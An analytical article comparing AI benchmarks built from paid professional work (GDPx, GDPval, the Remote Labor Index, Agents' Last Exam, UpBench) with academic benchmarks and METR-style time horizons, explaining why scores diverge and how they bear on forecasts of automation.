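SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, objects instead that broad suites test the wrong work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come mainly from sectors where the strongest models bring a high return. If so, a suite that chooses tasks by share of GDP, or from the O\*NET list of occupations, consists largely of work where better models make little difference. They think using such a suite to track the best models is a mistake, and they call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for that purpose, partly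 because OpenAI designed it before agents were in wide use. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also argue that many tasks already aren't worth the price of running Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a stronger successor.

Their own suite, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI research that improves AI. It leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% at launch in early November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the record to 19.3% by the end of the month. At launch, nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks. Yet the best models pass most of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which come from banking, consulting and law. Depending on the suite, a forecaster could conclude that AI is close to mastering legal and financial work or far from it.

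Scores on GDPx are low partly because its builders wanted tasks hard enough to separate future models, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam guaranteed low scores at the start. Safety filters also stop some models from attempting certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, which lowers their overall scores.

Whether sampling by GDP is a mistake depends on the milestone being forecast. A forecast of when AI could do most remote work has to account for insurance offices and government departments, because a lot of remote work happens there. For a forecast of when AI could replace AI researchers, GDPval's concierge and shipping clerk tasks are mostly irrelevant, and a suite with tasks from AI research is more useful.

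### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different explanations of the low opening scores. Scale AI blamed unreliability over a whole project. Clark's OSWorld example suggests that a low start may show little more than that a new test is hard. Brand and Burnham pointed out that the Remote Labor Index has long projects and that AI is generally weaker with images and sound than with text. These explanations lead to different forecasts. Weakness with images could disappear as models get better at processing them, and would matter little for a milestone that involves mostly code and text, while unreliability over a whole project would hold AI back in nearly every kind of work.

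People also disagree about whether tasks that take a person longer are harder for AI. Forecasts that use time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder. Liu listed long-running work among the things agents found difficult, and in OSWorld 2.0, performance fell sharply as tasks grew longer. The Remote Labor Index showed no such drop, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to use time horizons for it.

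Even if length predicts difficulty, a time horizon from one kind of work may not apply to another. In the Epoch AI article, Ho cites a finding that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures but grow at the same rate, roughly two doublings a year. A gap of that size is five to seven doublings, so visual work would trail by about three years.

Forecasters also disagree about the shape of the curve. Hinchcliffe notes that the best score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months, and warns that extending this pace to 2030 may be unsafe. The pace must end well before then, because a score of 41.3% can double only once without exceeding 100%. After that, the forecast date depends on how quickly AI learns to do the remaining projects, and the early rise is weak evidence of that speed. Time horizons have no such ceiling, but their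 growth is also hard to extrapolate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and that the answer can change a forecast enormously.

Forecasting a milestone from a score also requires an assumption about what score the milestone needs. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) called METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI would need a horizon of three years, at an 80% success rate, before an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. He cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This was one of several changes that moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.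 By August the group counted uncertainty about the required horizon among the method's "huge weaknesses" and preferred to base its forecast on how much AI speeds up engineers.

Paid-work suites have the same problem, and their builders disagree with some critics about how much a perfect score would prove. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but could not do the new jobs those people moved into. They argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have general skills like a person's and could therefore learn the new jobs too. Ho's podcast example suggests this would be harder, because some of the work that matters becomes visible only after AI has taken over the rest, and a suite can't include tasks that nobody has noticed yet.

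## Why some suites score far below academic benchmarks

In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 95% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark. By July, human evaluators had accepted its work on fewer than one in six freelance projects. The table compares four of its scores. The first two come from Anthropic's system card for the model (a report on its abilities and risks), the third from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026), and the fourth from the Center for AI Safety.

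| Test | Type | What the AI must do | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Academic | Fix software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable | 95% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Academic | Fix harder problems, with larger changes across several files | 80% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Paid work | Redo a professional's past project and get full marks from an automatic grader | 22.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid work | Produce a deliverable that a client would accept | 15.8% |

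Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam with more than 250 professionals, who submitted past projects that had taken them days or weeks. Sun and colleagues give an example of a suitable task: putting a running cheetah into a video of a different race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out of each frame, placing it in the new scene and matching the colors.

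Fable 5's safeguards explain almost none of the gap. They send some biology and cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which greatly affects scores on some tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with the older model's help and 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. But on Agents' Last Exam, the same article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, close to its overall score.

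Other tests don't fit the pattern in the four scores, where AI does well on academic benchmarks and badly on paid work. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a useful example because it has an official GDPval score, which Fable 5 lacks. The academic scores below are from Anthropic's system card, and the APEX-Agents score is from Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

| Test | Type | GPT-5.5 |
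|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Paid work | 84.9% of comparisons won or tied |
| SWE-bench Pro | Academic | 58.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic | 52.2% |
| APEX-Agents | Paid work | 38.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Paid work | 24.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Paid work | 6.3% |

GPT-5.5's highest and lowest scores are both on suites built from paid work. One measures how often the model beats an expert in a comparison and the other how often it passes a task, but that difference doesn't fully explain a gap of 79 points. SWE-Lancer also belongs near the top, because an earlier OpenAI model solved 81.4% of its coding tasks. Fable 5 passed 45.0% of APEX-Agents tasks in June, and the best model has since passed 82.4% of tasks on a revised version.

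Academic benchmarks can also be hard. Cognition's FrontierCode uses changes that programmers made to open-source software, much as SWE-bench does. Fable 5 passed 48.8% of the main set and 30.2% of a smaller set called Diamond. The low scores on the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam must have more specific causes.

### Animations and spreadsheets

GDPval's deliverables are mostly text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index leans towards visual and audio work.

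Scores on the SWE-bench family suggest how much pictures can matter. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, solved 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 92.2% of a version that covers nine programming languages. It solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Multimodal, whose problem descriptions include screenshots and design mock-ups. The sets contain different problems, so pictures may not account for the whole drop.

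GDPval's results by file type are less clear. Patwardhan and colleagues found that even GPT-5, the best model on plain text, had a low win rate on it, so text was not the easy case. The occupations that produce plain text also differ from those that produce slides, which makes it hard to tell whether the format or the work explains the results. GDPval also has too few deliverables like those in the Remote Labor Index to test this properly.

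*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a second suite of Upwork jobs, offers a better comparison. It contains 322 fixed-price jobs in eight categories, which include writing, translation, accounting and software but not design, video or audio. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19.9% of these jobs on its first try, compared with 0.8% of the Remote Labor Index, even though the UpBench agents had no web access and only simple tools for reading text attachments. However, the researchers, who work for Upwork, deliberately chose simple, well-defined jobs. The two suites therefore differ in both type of work and difficulty, and the results don't show how much each contributed to the gap in scores.

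The UpBench results are also evidence against a simple rule that AI does well on text. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 68% of the software jobs and 56% of the engineering and architecture jobs. It completed only 21% of the administrative jobs, which are mostly data entry and transcription, and 17% of the translations, although there were only 12 of those.

File types explain even less of the low scores on Agents' Last Exam. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of its public tasks, so Sun and colleagues also reported results for 105 tasks that an agent can attempt by typing commands. GPT-5.5 passed 23.3% of these, slightly below its overall 24.0%. It passed 82% of Terminal-Bench, an academic benchmark in which agents also work by typing commands.

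In Anthropic's comparison from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0%. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Reading a chart is different from making an animation, but these scores suggest that visual perception alone is not enough for design work. The mix of tasks probably explains much of the low score on the Remote Labor Index but little of the low score on Agents' Last Exam.

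### Twenty requirements at 95% each

One serious flaw can make a client reject a whole project. Suppose a brief has 20 requirements and an AI has a 95% chance of meeting each one, whatever happens with the others. Its chance of meeting all 20 is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of meeting each of a project's 20 requirements, independently of the others. A grader who gives partial credit would award it 95% on average, but a client who needs all 20 requirements met would accept only 36% of its projects. The gap between the two scores is much smaller when a task has few requirements.

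| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average score with partial credit | Tasks with 4 requirements passed | Tasks with 20 requirements passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

In Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 met every criterion only 16.9% of the time on the public tasks of the Legal Agent Benchmark. According to *System Card*, a Hacker News thread that quotes the card, it met 92.0% of the criteria on average. If the model had a 92% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would meet all of them about 17% of the time on tasks with about 21 criteria.

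Strict grading can also fail work that is essentially correct. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses a customer-support suite called ThinkingBox-Bench, which compares the final state of a database with the correct state. An agent that makes the right decision but records it with a nonstandard value in one field fails the task.

Agents' Last Exam reports both kinds of score, so its results can show how much the scoring rule matters. Sun and colleagues sort the public tasks into three overlapping tiers. Fable 5's results on each tier were as follows:

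| Tier | Tasks | Passed in full | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 5.2% |

Partial credit almost doubles the score in the easiest tier. In the hardest tier, Fable 5 got almost nothing even with partial credit, so it was far from finishing those tasks. However, partial credit is limited because many tasks start with a condition that the work must satisfy, such as a file that opens without errors, and an agent that misses it gets zero for the whole task.

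All-or-nothing grading alone doesn't explain why some suites have lower scores than others. A SWE-bench fix must pass the tests and an APEX-Agents answer must meet every requirement, yet the best models now pass more than 80% of the tasks in each. APEX-Agents tasks have only four requirements on average, which makes full marks easier to get.

Requirements aren't independent, either. When Gemini 3 Flash led APEX-Agents in January 2026, its average rubric score was 39.5%. If requirements were independent, it would have passed about 2% of tasks with four requirements. It actually passed 24% of all tasks, and tasks with only one or two requirements probably don't account for the whole difference. Failures cluster because an agent that opens the wrong file, for example, will probably fail every requirement in the task. A real AI that met 95% of requirements would therefore probably complete more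 than the 36% of 20-requirement projects that independence implies.

In the Remote Labor Index, one serious fault, such as a malformed 3D model, can make an otherwise acceptable deliverable fail, even though the suite uses no list of requirements. In GDPval, a flawed deliverable still wins if the grader thinks the expert's is worse. This difference in grading probably contributes to the gap between the two suites' scores.

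### More time, better tools and a critic

Brand and Burnham suspected that the first scores on the Remote Labor Index understated what AI could do. Besides facing the one-hour limit and the shortage of software, the agents had tools that were poorly suited to the work. They worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable alternatives. Another scaffold steered agents towards Google's Veo 3 for making videos, and the videos had Veo's faults, such as garbled lettering.

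The current setup gives agents far more resources. Besides the 24-hour limit and the extra software, an agent gets a powerful graphics chip when it needs one. The budget is $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) cost more. The computers still run Linux, so the agents use free programs such as GIMP and FreeCAD where a freelancer might use Photoshop or Fusion 360.

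The Center for AI Safety says the most useful addition was a second agent that criticises each deliverable. Agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and with a critic, a larger budget leads to better deliverables. The center introduced the critic along with three new models, so the critic's effect on the scores can't be separated from the effect of the models.

The available scores put a rough limit on how much elicitation could have added. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even with a longer time limit and better software. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%, and GPT-5.5, with a critic and a larger budget, scored 6.3%. If the new setup accounted for the whole gain between those two models, elicitation more than doubled the score but added less than 4 points. GPT-5.5 still scored 79 points below its GDPval score.

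GDPval's improved prompt instructed GPT-5 to convert every page or slide to an image and inspect it before submitting. The share of agents that inspected their work this way rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had spoiled more than half of the PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with very bad formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The researchers also had GPT-5 attempt each task four times and pick the best result. Its win rate rose by 5 points as a result, which is useful but small compared with the gaps between suites.

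The choice of scaffold sometimes changes a score substantially. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of tasks with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 20.5% with OpenClaw. A tester who had used only Codex would have reported about a third of the pass rate the model reached with OpenClaw. Such a large gap seems unusual, because GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% with five different scaffolds. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-built systems, the choice of model makes about three times as much difference as the choice of scaffold.

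Spending more does not guarantee a much better result. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks and cost about $2,400 to run on all three tiers, while GPT-5.5 with the Cursor scaffold passed 20.7% for about $180.

### Complete briefs and missing feedback

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much a complete brief helps by cutting GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. This test used an earlier version of the tasks, so its win rates aren't comparable with the headline ones.

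GDPval's high scores depend partly on its detailed briefs. That can explain why AI does less well in an office than on GDPval, but it explains less well why AI scores low on the Remote Labor Index, which also provides a full brief and all the input files. The Remote Labor Index's briefs may be a little vaguer than GDPval's, since the researchers kept close to what clients had written.

UpBench measures how much worse AI does without feedback. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An AI completes a job only if its work satisfies every critical and important criterion. When an AI failed, a freelancer explained why its work missed each unmet criterion, and the AI tried again.

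| AI system | Completed on first try | Completed after one round of feedback | Success rate of second tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Feedback from freelancers added 11 to 14 points. The gain would have been slightly larger if every failed job had received a second try. But the freelancers' comments were probably more systematic than a busy client's would be. The published procedure also lists the criteria among the AI's inputs, so the AI seems to have known from the start what the graders would check. Upwork has a commercial interest in showing that AI works best with human help, although the size of the gain is plausible.

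About four out of five second tries still failed, so lack of feedback is a minor reason for the low scores on simple jobs like these. It may matter more for the design projects in the Remote Labor Index, because clients often know what they want only after they see a draft. Nobody seems to have tested this on the index. GDPval is also one-shot, so lack of feedback can't explain the large gap between the two suites' scores.

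### Tasks chosen for their difficulty

A suite's opening score depends on how difficult its builders tried to make it. Kan and colleagues, who built GDPx with 14 specialist data companies, say it takes real expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that the best models solve less than 20% of the time and that is hard for the right reasons. They also say the best model often starts above 50% on other benchmarks. On GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%.

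The finance and legal tasks in GDPx also use all-or-nothing grading by default. Almost every model scored zero on them, so Kan and colleagues used partial credit for a second leaderboard. Two causes of low scores apply to these tasks, and a zero gives little information about how close a model came to passing.

Results on other legal tests support the idea that builders largely choose how difficult a suite is. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from the data company Snorkel AI, lists a legal suite, also built by Snorkel AI, in which the best model passes 46.0% of the tasks. All these tasks are legal work with text and documents, so neither the field nor the file type can explain a range from zero to 46%.

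Tasks for Agents' Last Exam were selected differently. Its builders rejected tasks that were too small, such as applying a color filter to a video, and tasks that no program could grade, such as designing a game with monsters. Those rules favor long and complicated work but don't require that AI fail at it. Only the hardest tier, which the builders describe as tasks that most agents fail completely, scores near zero more or less by definition. Fable 5 passed only about a third of the easiest tier, so task selection explains only part of the model's overall score of 22.0%.

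To look for other reasons, Sun and colleagues classified the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 failed. In about three quarters of these, the model had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script instead of using the software a professional would choose. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge of the field, which academic coding benchmarks hardly test.

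Scores on Agents' Last Exam have since risen, but its public tasks have also changed. The table includes results from an older task set in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*.

| Public task set | Tasks | Best system | Best pass rate | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | – | – |
| Older set, later results | 147 | Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 38.2% | 34.2% |
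| Version 1.1 | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 43.4% | 42.6% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each used the same scaffold on the last two sets, yet scored 5 and 8 points higher on version 1.1. Comparing 24.0% with 45.9% would therefore overstate the progress. The rise from 24.0% to 38.2% is a better estimate of the gain from newer models, because the June set and the older set are nearly the same size.

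The Remote Labor Index was not filtered to keep only projects that AI had failed, but it excluded content writing, which lowered its initial score by an unknown amount. Humanity's Last Exam used a much stricter filter, and its best scores have still risen far above where they started.

### Which causes would fade with better models

| Cause of low scores | Is it part of the test's design? | What better models would change |
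|---|---|---|
| Visual, audio and 3D work | Yes | The effect shrinks as models improve at that work |
| All-or-nothing acceptance | Yes | The penalty shrinks fast once models rarely miss a requirement |
| Weak elicitation | No, testers can fix it | Models that check their own work depend less on the scaffold |
| No feedback from a client | Yes | Some effect remains, because even a perfect model can't ask what the client prefers |
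| Selection for difficulty | Yes, when builders choose the tasks | The effect fades unless the builders replace the tasks |

The first cause may already be weakening. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but only from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam. Chart-reading scores also rose by almost 29 points, though Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had already made much of that gain without a similar jump on the index.

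All-or-nothing grading can make a steady improvement look sudden. Imagine that every project in the Remote Labor Index had 20 independent requirements. The best score at launch, 2.5%, would correspond to an 83% chance of meeting each requirement. Fable 5's 15.8% would correspond to 91%, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% to 96%. A 99% chance would give a score of 82%. The real projects don't work like this, but the example shows how a 13-point gain in reliability on each requirement could raise the automation rate by 39 points.

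The effect of choosing tasks that today's models fail fades only if the tasks stay the same. The filter doesn't predict which tasks the next generation will fail, so scores on a fixed set tend to rise. But builders often renew their tests. Snorkel AI says a new public set for Agents' Last Exam will come out about every six months, and SemiAnalysis is already hiring for a second version of GDPx. If each new version is as hard for the models of its day as the first, the best score could stay low for years while the models improve a great deal.

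## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This holds fairly well for software. It fails on the mixed projects of the Remote Labor Index, and a large study of written work found only a weak relation between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

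*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 software and research tasks. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

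The researchers first timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow person distorts less. Next, each AI agent tried every task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers then fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

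Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope, β, measures how much harder a task gets when its length doubles. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on these tasks was about 0.6. With that slope, an invented agent with a horizon of 2 hours would have these chances:

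| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

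The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months.

If the slope β were zero, an agent would do equally well on short and long tasks, and no task length would mark the limit of its ability. METR therefore leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models have a slope below 0.25. Software tasks pass this test easily. In the data from Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of the time a task takes people accounts for about 80% of the variation in success.

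The time a task takes people doesn't determine whether an AI will succeed at it, though. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's measurements in 2026

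By early 2026, the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributed the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated. The suite had few long tasks, and many of their lengths were guesses. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. From May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

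METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". In a press report on the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can handle is doubling every 3.6 months.

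METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For these tasks, length matters less than whether the answer can be checked automatically.

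In an outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range, but tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily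 for longer tasks.

### Hours and success on the Remote Labor Index

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index come with the hours that the professional reported. The Center for AI Safety grouped these projects by hours and compared AI models' pass rates across the groups. Pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The center concluded that a time horizon fits the index poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

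The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game are quick jobs for a skilled professional, but AI still fails at them. Digital art and coding can take a person hours, and current models finish some of this work in minutes.

This is a little surprising given how the index marks projects. If longer projects had more requirements, they would be more likely to contain a serious fault and would fail more often. Perhaps a professional's hours mostly reflect slow handwork, such as drawing or typing, that gives an AI few extra chances to make mistakes. METR makes a similar point when it defines a task. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because people could solve them separately. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

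### Sixty thousand ratings of written work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a research group at MIT, is the largest test of how task length relates to AI success. It started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to pick those where a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. After further checks, 11,536 tasks remained, and the published results cover 6,648 of them.

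GPT-5 wrote concrete examples of each task, each about 150 words long and with all the information a worker would need. Each of 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered some of the examples in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that an example was realistic. They then rated five answers to it, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers collected 60,845 ratings.

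The scale ran from 1 to 9 and was about how a manager would see the work:

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers at this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 60.0% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 49.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

In the main results, an answer counts as a success if it scores at least 7. This is a lower bar than in the Remote Labor Index, where the AI has to match the professional's own deliverable.

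Overall, tasks that took people longer were only slightly harder for AI. When a task took ten times as long, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, which would lower a 60% chance of success by about 6.6 percentage points. The drop is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, roughly a third of the level below which METR considers a time horizon meaningless. Longer tasks were significantly harder in about half of the 22 job families, such as management and computing. In the others, which include law and health care, there was no detectable difference.

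Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways AI could improve. If success rates drop steeply as tasks get longer, AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a given length within a short time, like a crashing wave. If success rates drop only slightly with length, success rises over time at all lengths together, like a tide. Their data look like a tide, since newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

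Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people about 1.5 hours rose from 60% to 70%. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. The estimated length of task a model could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which appears faster than METR's latest figure for software.

But a doubling time means little when the curve is this flat. If a model's success rate on some task rose from 60% to 65%, its horizon would lengthen by about 28% on METR's typical slope, but would become six times as long on the slope in the MIT study. The study's curve for all 41 models crosses 50% at about 100 hours, although many of the models were small or old. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study's period, at 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. Because the curve is so flat, Mertens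 and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

The doubling-time estimate was unstable between versions of the study. In the first version, from March 2026, Mertens and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.8 months from about 17,000 ratings. With more data, the slope barely changed, but the estimated doubling time fell by almost a third.

The study also projects future success rates by assuming that the log-odds of success keep rising at the same pace. The table applies the published coefficients to tasks of three lengths, at the minimally sufficient standard.

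| Start of year | 6-minute task | 2.75-hour task (the median) | 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 81% | 73% | 62% |
| 2027 | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| 2028 | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| 2029 | 93% | 90% | 85% |
| 2030 | 96% | 93% | 89% |

Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030. The range is 85–96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for better work. Success close to 100% at the average worker's standard might take until 2035. They consider these projections an upper bound, since developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power as fast as before. The newest model in the data dates from August 2025, so even the figures for 2026 are extrapolations.

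The tasks were also easier than much real work. The study used GPT-5 to check that a language model could complete each example from the text alone, which excluded jobs that involve opening files, using software or going back and forth with a client. The study's success rates are therefore a poor guide to work like the ring or the apartment plans in the Remote Labor Index.

### Whether noisy hours could hide a slope

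A flat curve of AI performance against task length might come from bad data. If the tasks in a suite all took about the same time, a real effect of length would be hard to see. Errors in the recorded hours can also hide the effect, because some projects that look long are really short.

Both studies cover a wide enough range of task lengths to test whether longer tasks are harder for AI. In the MIT study, the middle 80% of tasks run from half an hour to 25 hours. The Center for AI Safety reports that the hours in the Remote Labor Index follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, the middle 80% of its projects should take between about 2 and 65 hours, a range of five doublings.

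Noise in task times is a more serious worry for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers reported their own hours and often rounded them. People also work at different speeds. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

A rough calculation shows that noise of this kind could hide a real effect of length. Fable 5 completed 38 projects, and 16% of all projects have no reported hours, so the margin of error on its slope is about 0.2 per doubling either way. If reported hours were typically off by a factor of two, the measured slope would be a little less than half the true one. A true slope of 0.6 would then appear as 0.26, just outside the margin of error around a flat line, while a true slope of 0.4 would appear as 0.17 and could go unnoticed. The flat result is therefore good evidence that length matters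 less on the index than it does in software, but weak evidence that it doesn't matter at all.

The MIT study has far more data than METR's. Mertens and colleagues simulated errors in the reported times and found that the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into the one they found. They also removed the shortest tasks from METR's data to check whether those alone made its curve steep, and the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99 per tenfold increase in task length.

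When the researchers compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope fell from 0.24 to 0.17 per tenfold increase in task length. This is evidence against the possibility that length matters within each occupation, but that the effect is hidden because occupations with long tasks happen to be those where AI does well. The Remote Labor Index is too small for a similar test, with only about ten projects in each of its 23 categories.

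Random errors aren't the only possible problem. A task that takes someone a week rarely fits into a 150-word description and a 700-word answer. Workers may have estimated the hours for the full job while rating an answer to a much smaller version of it. The researchers argue that the word limit should have hurt the answers to long tasks and so made the curve steeper. That would be true if raters expected a week's worth of work, but they may have been satisfied with a good summary. Timing people as they do some of the examples under the same word limit would help to settle this.

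### From a software horizon to mixed remote work

If length doesn't predict difficulty, a forecaster can't use a time horizon measured on coding tasks to predict a success rate on freelance work. For example, assume that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, in line with press reports, and that METR's typical slope applies. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index take much less than 40 hours, so it should complete about 70% of them, but it completed only 20.8%.

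Adjusting the horizon for this kind of work could match the overall score but would still give the wrong success rates for projects of different lengths. A forecaster could justify the adjustment by saying that horizons differ between kinds of work. METR makes a similar argument, and found that horizons in very different fields have grown exponentially even where they started far apart. A horizon of 1.7 hours, 24 times shorter than the one for software, would reproduce GPT-6 Astra's overall score. But an AI with that horizon should complete about 46% of the 2-hour projects and 4% of the 65-hour ones, and the July results for earlier models showed no such drop.

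The reply is stronger for a single kind of work. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in fields such as coding, and METR found the same in competitive programming and math contests. The method can still be useful in these fields, especially for a milestone that is mostly software work. The weak slope for computing jobs in the MIT study doesn't contradict this pattern, because the models in that study wrote short answers instead of building and running programs.

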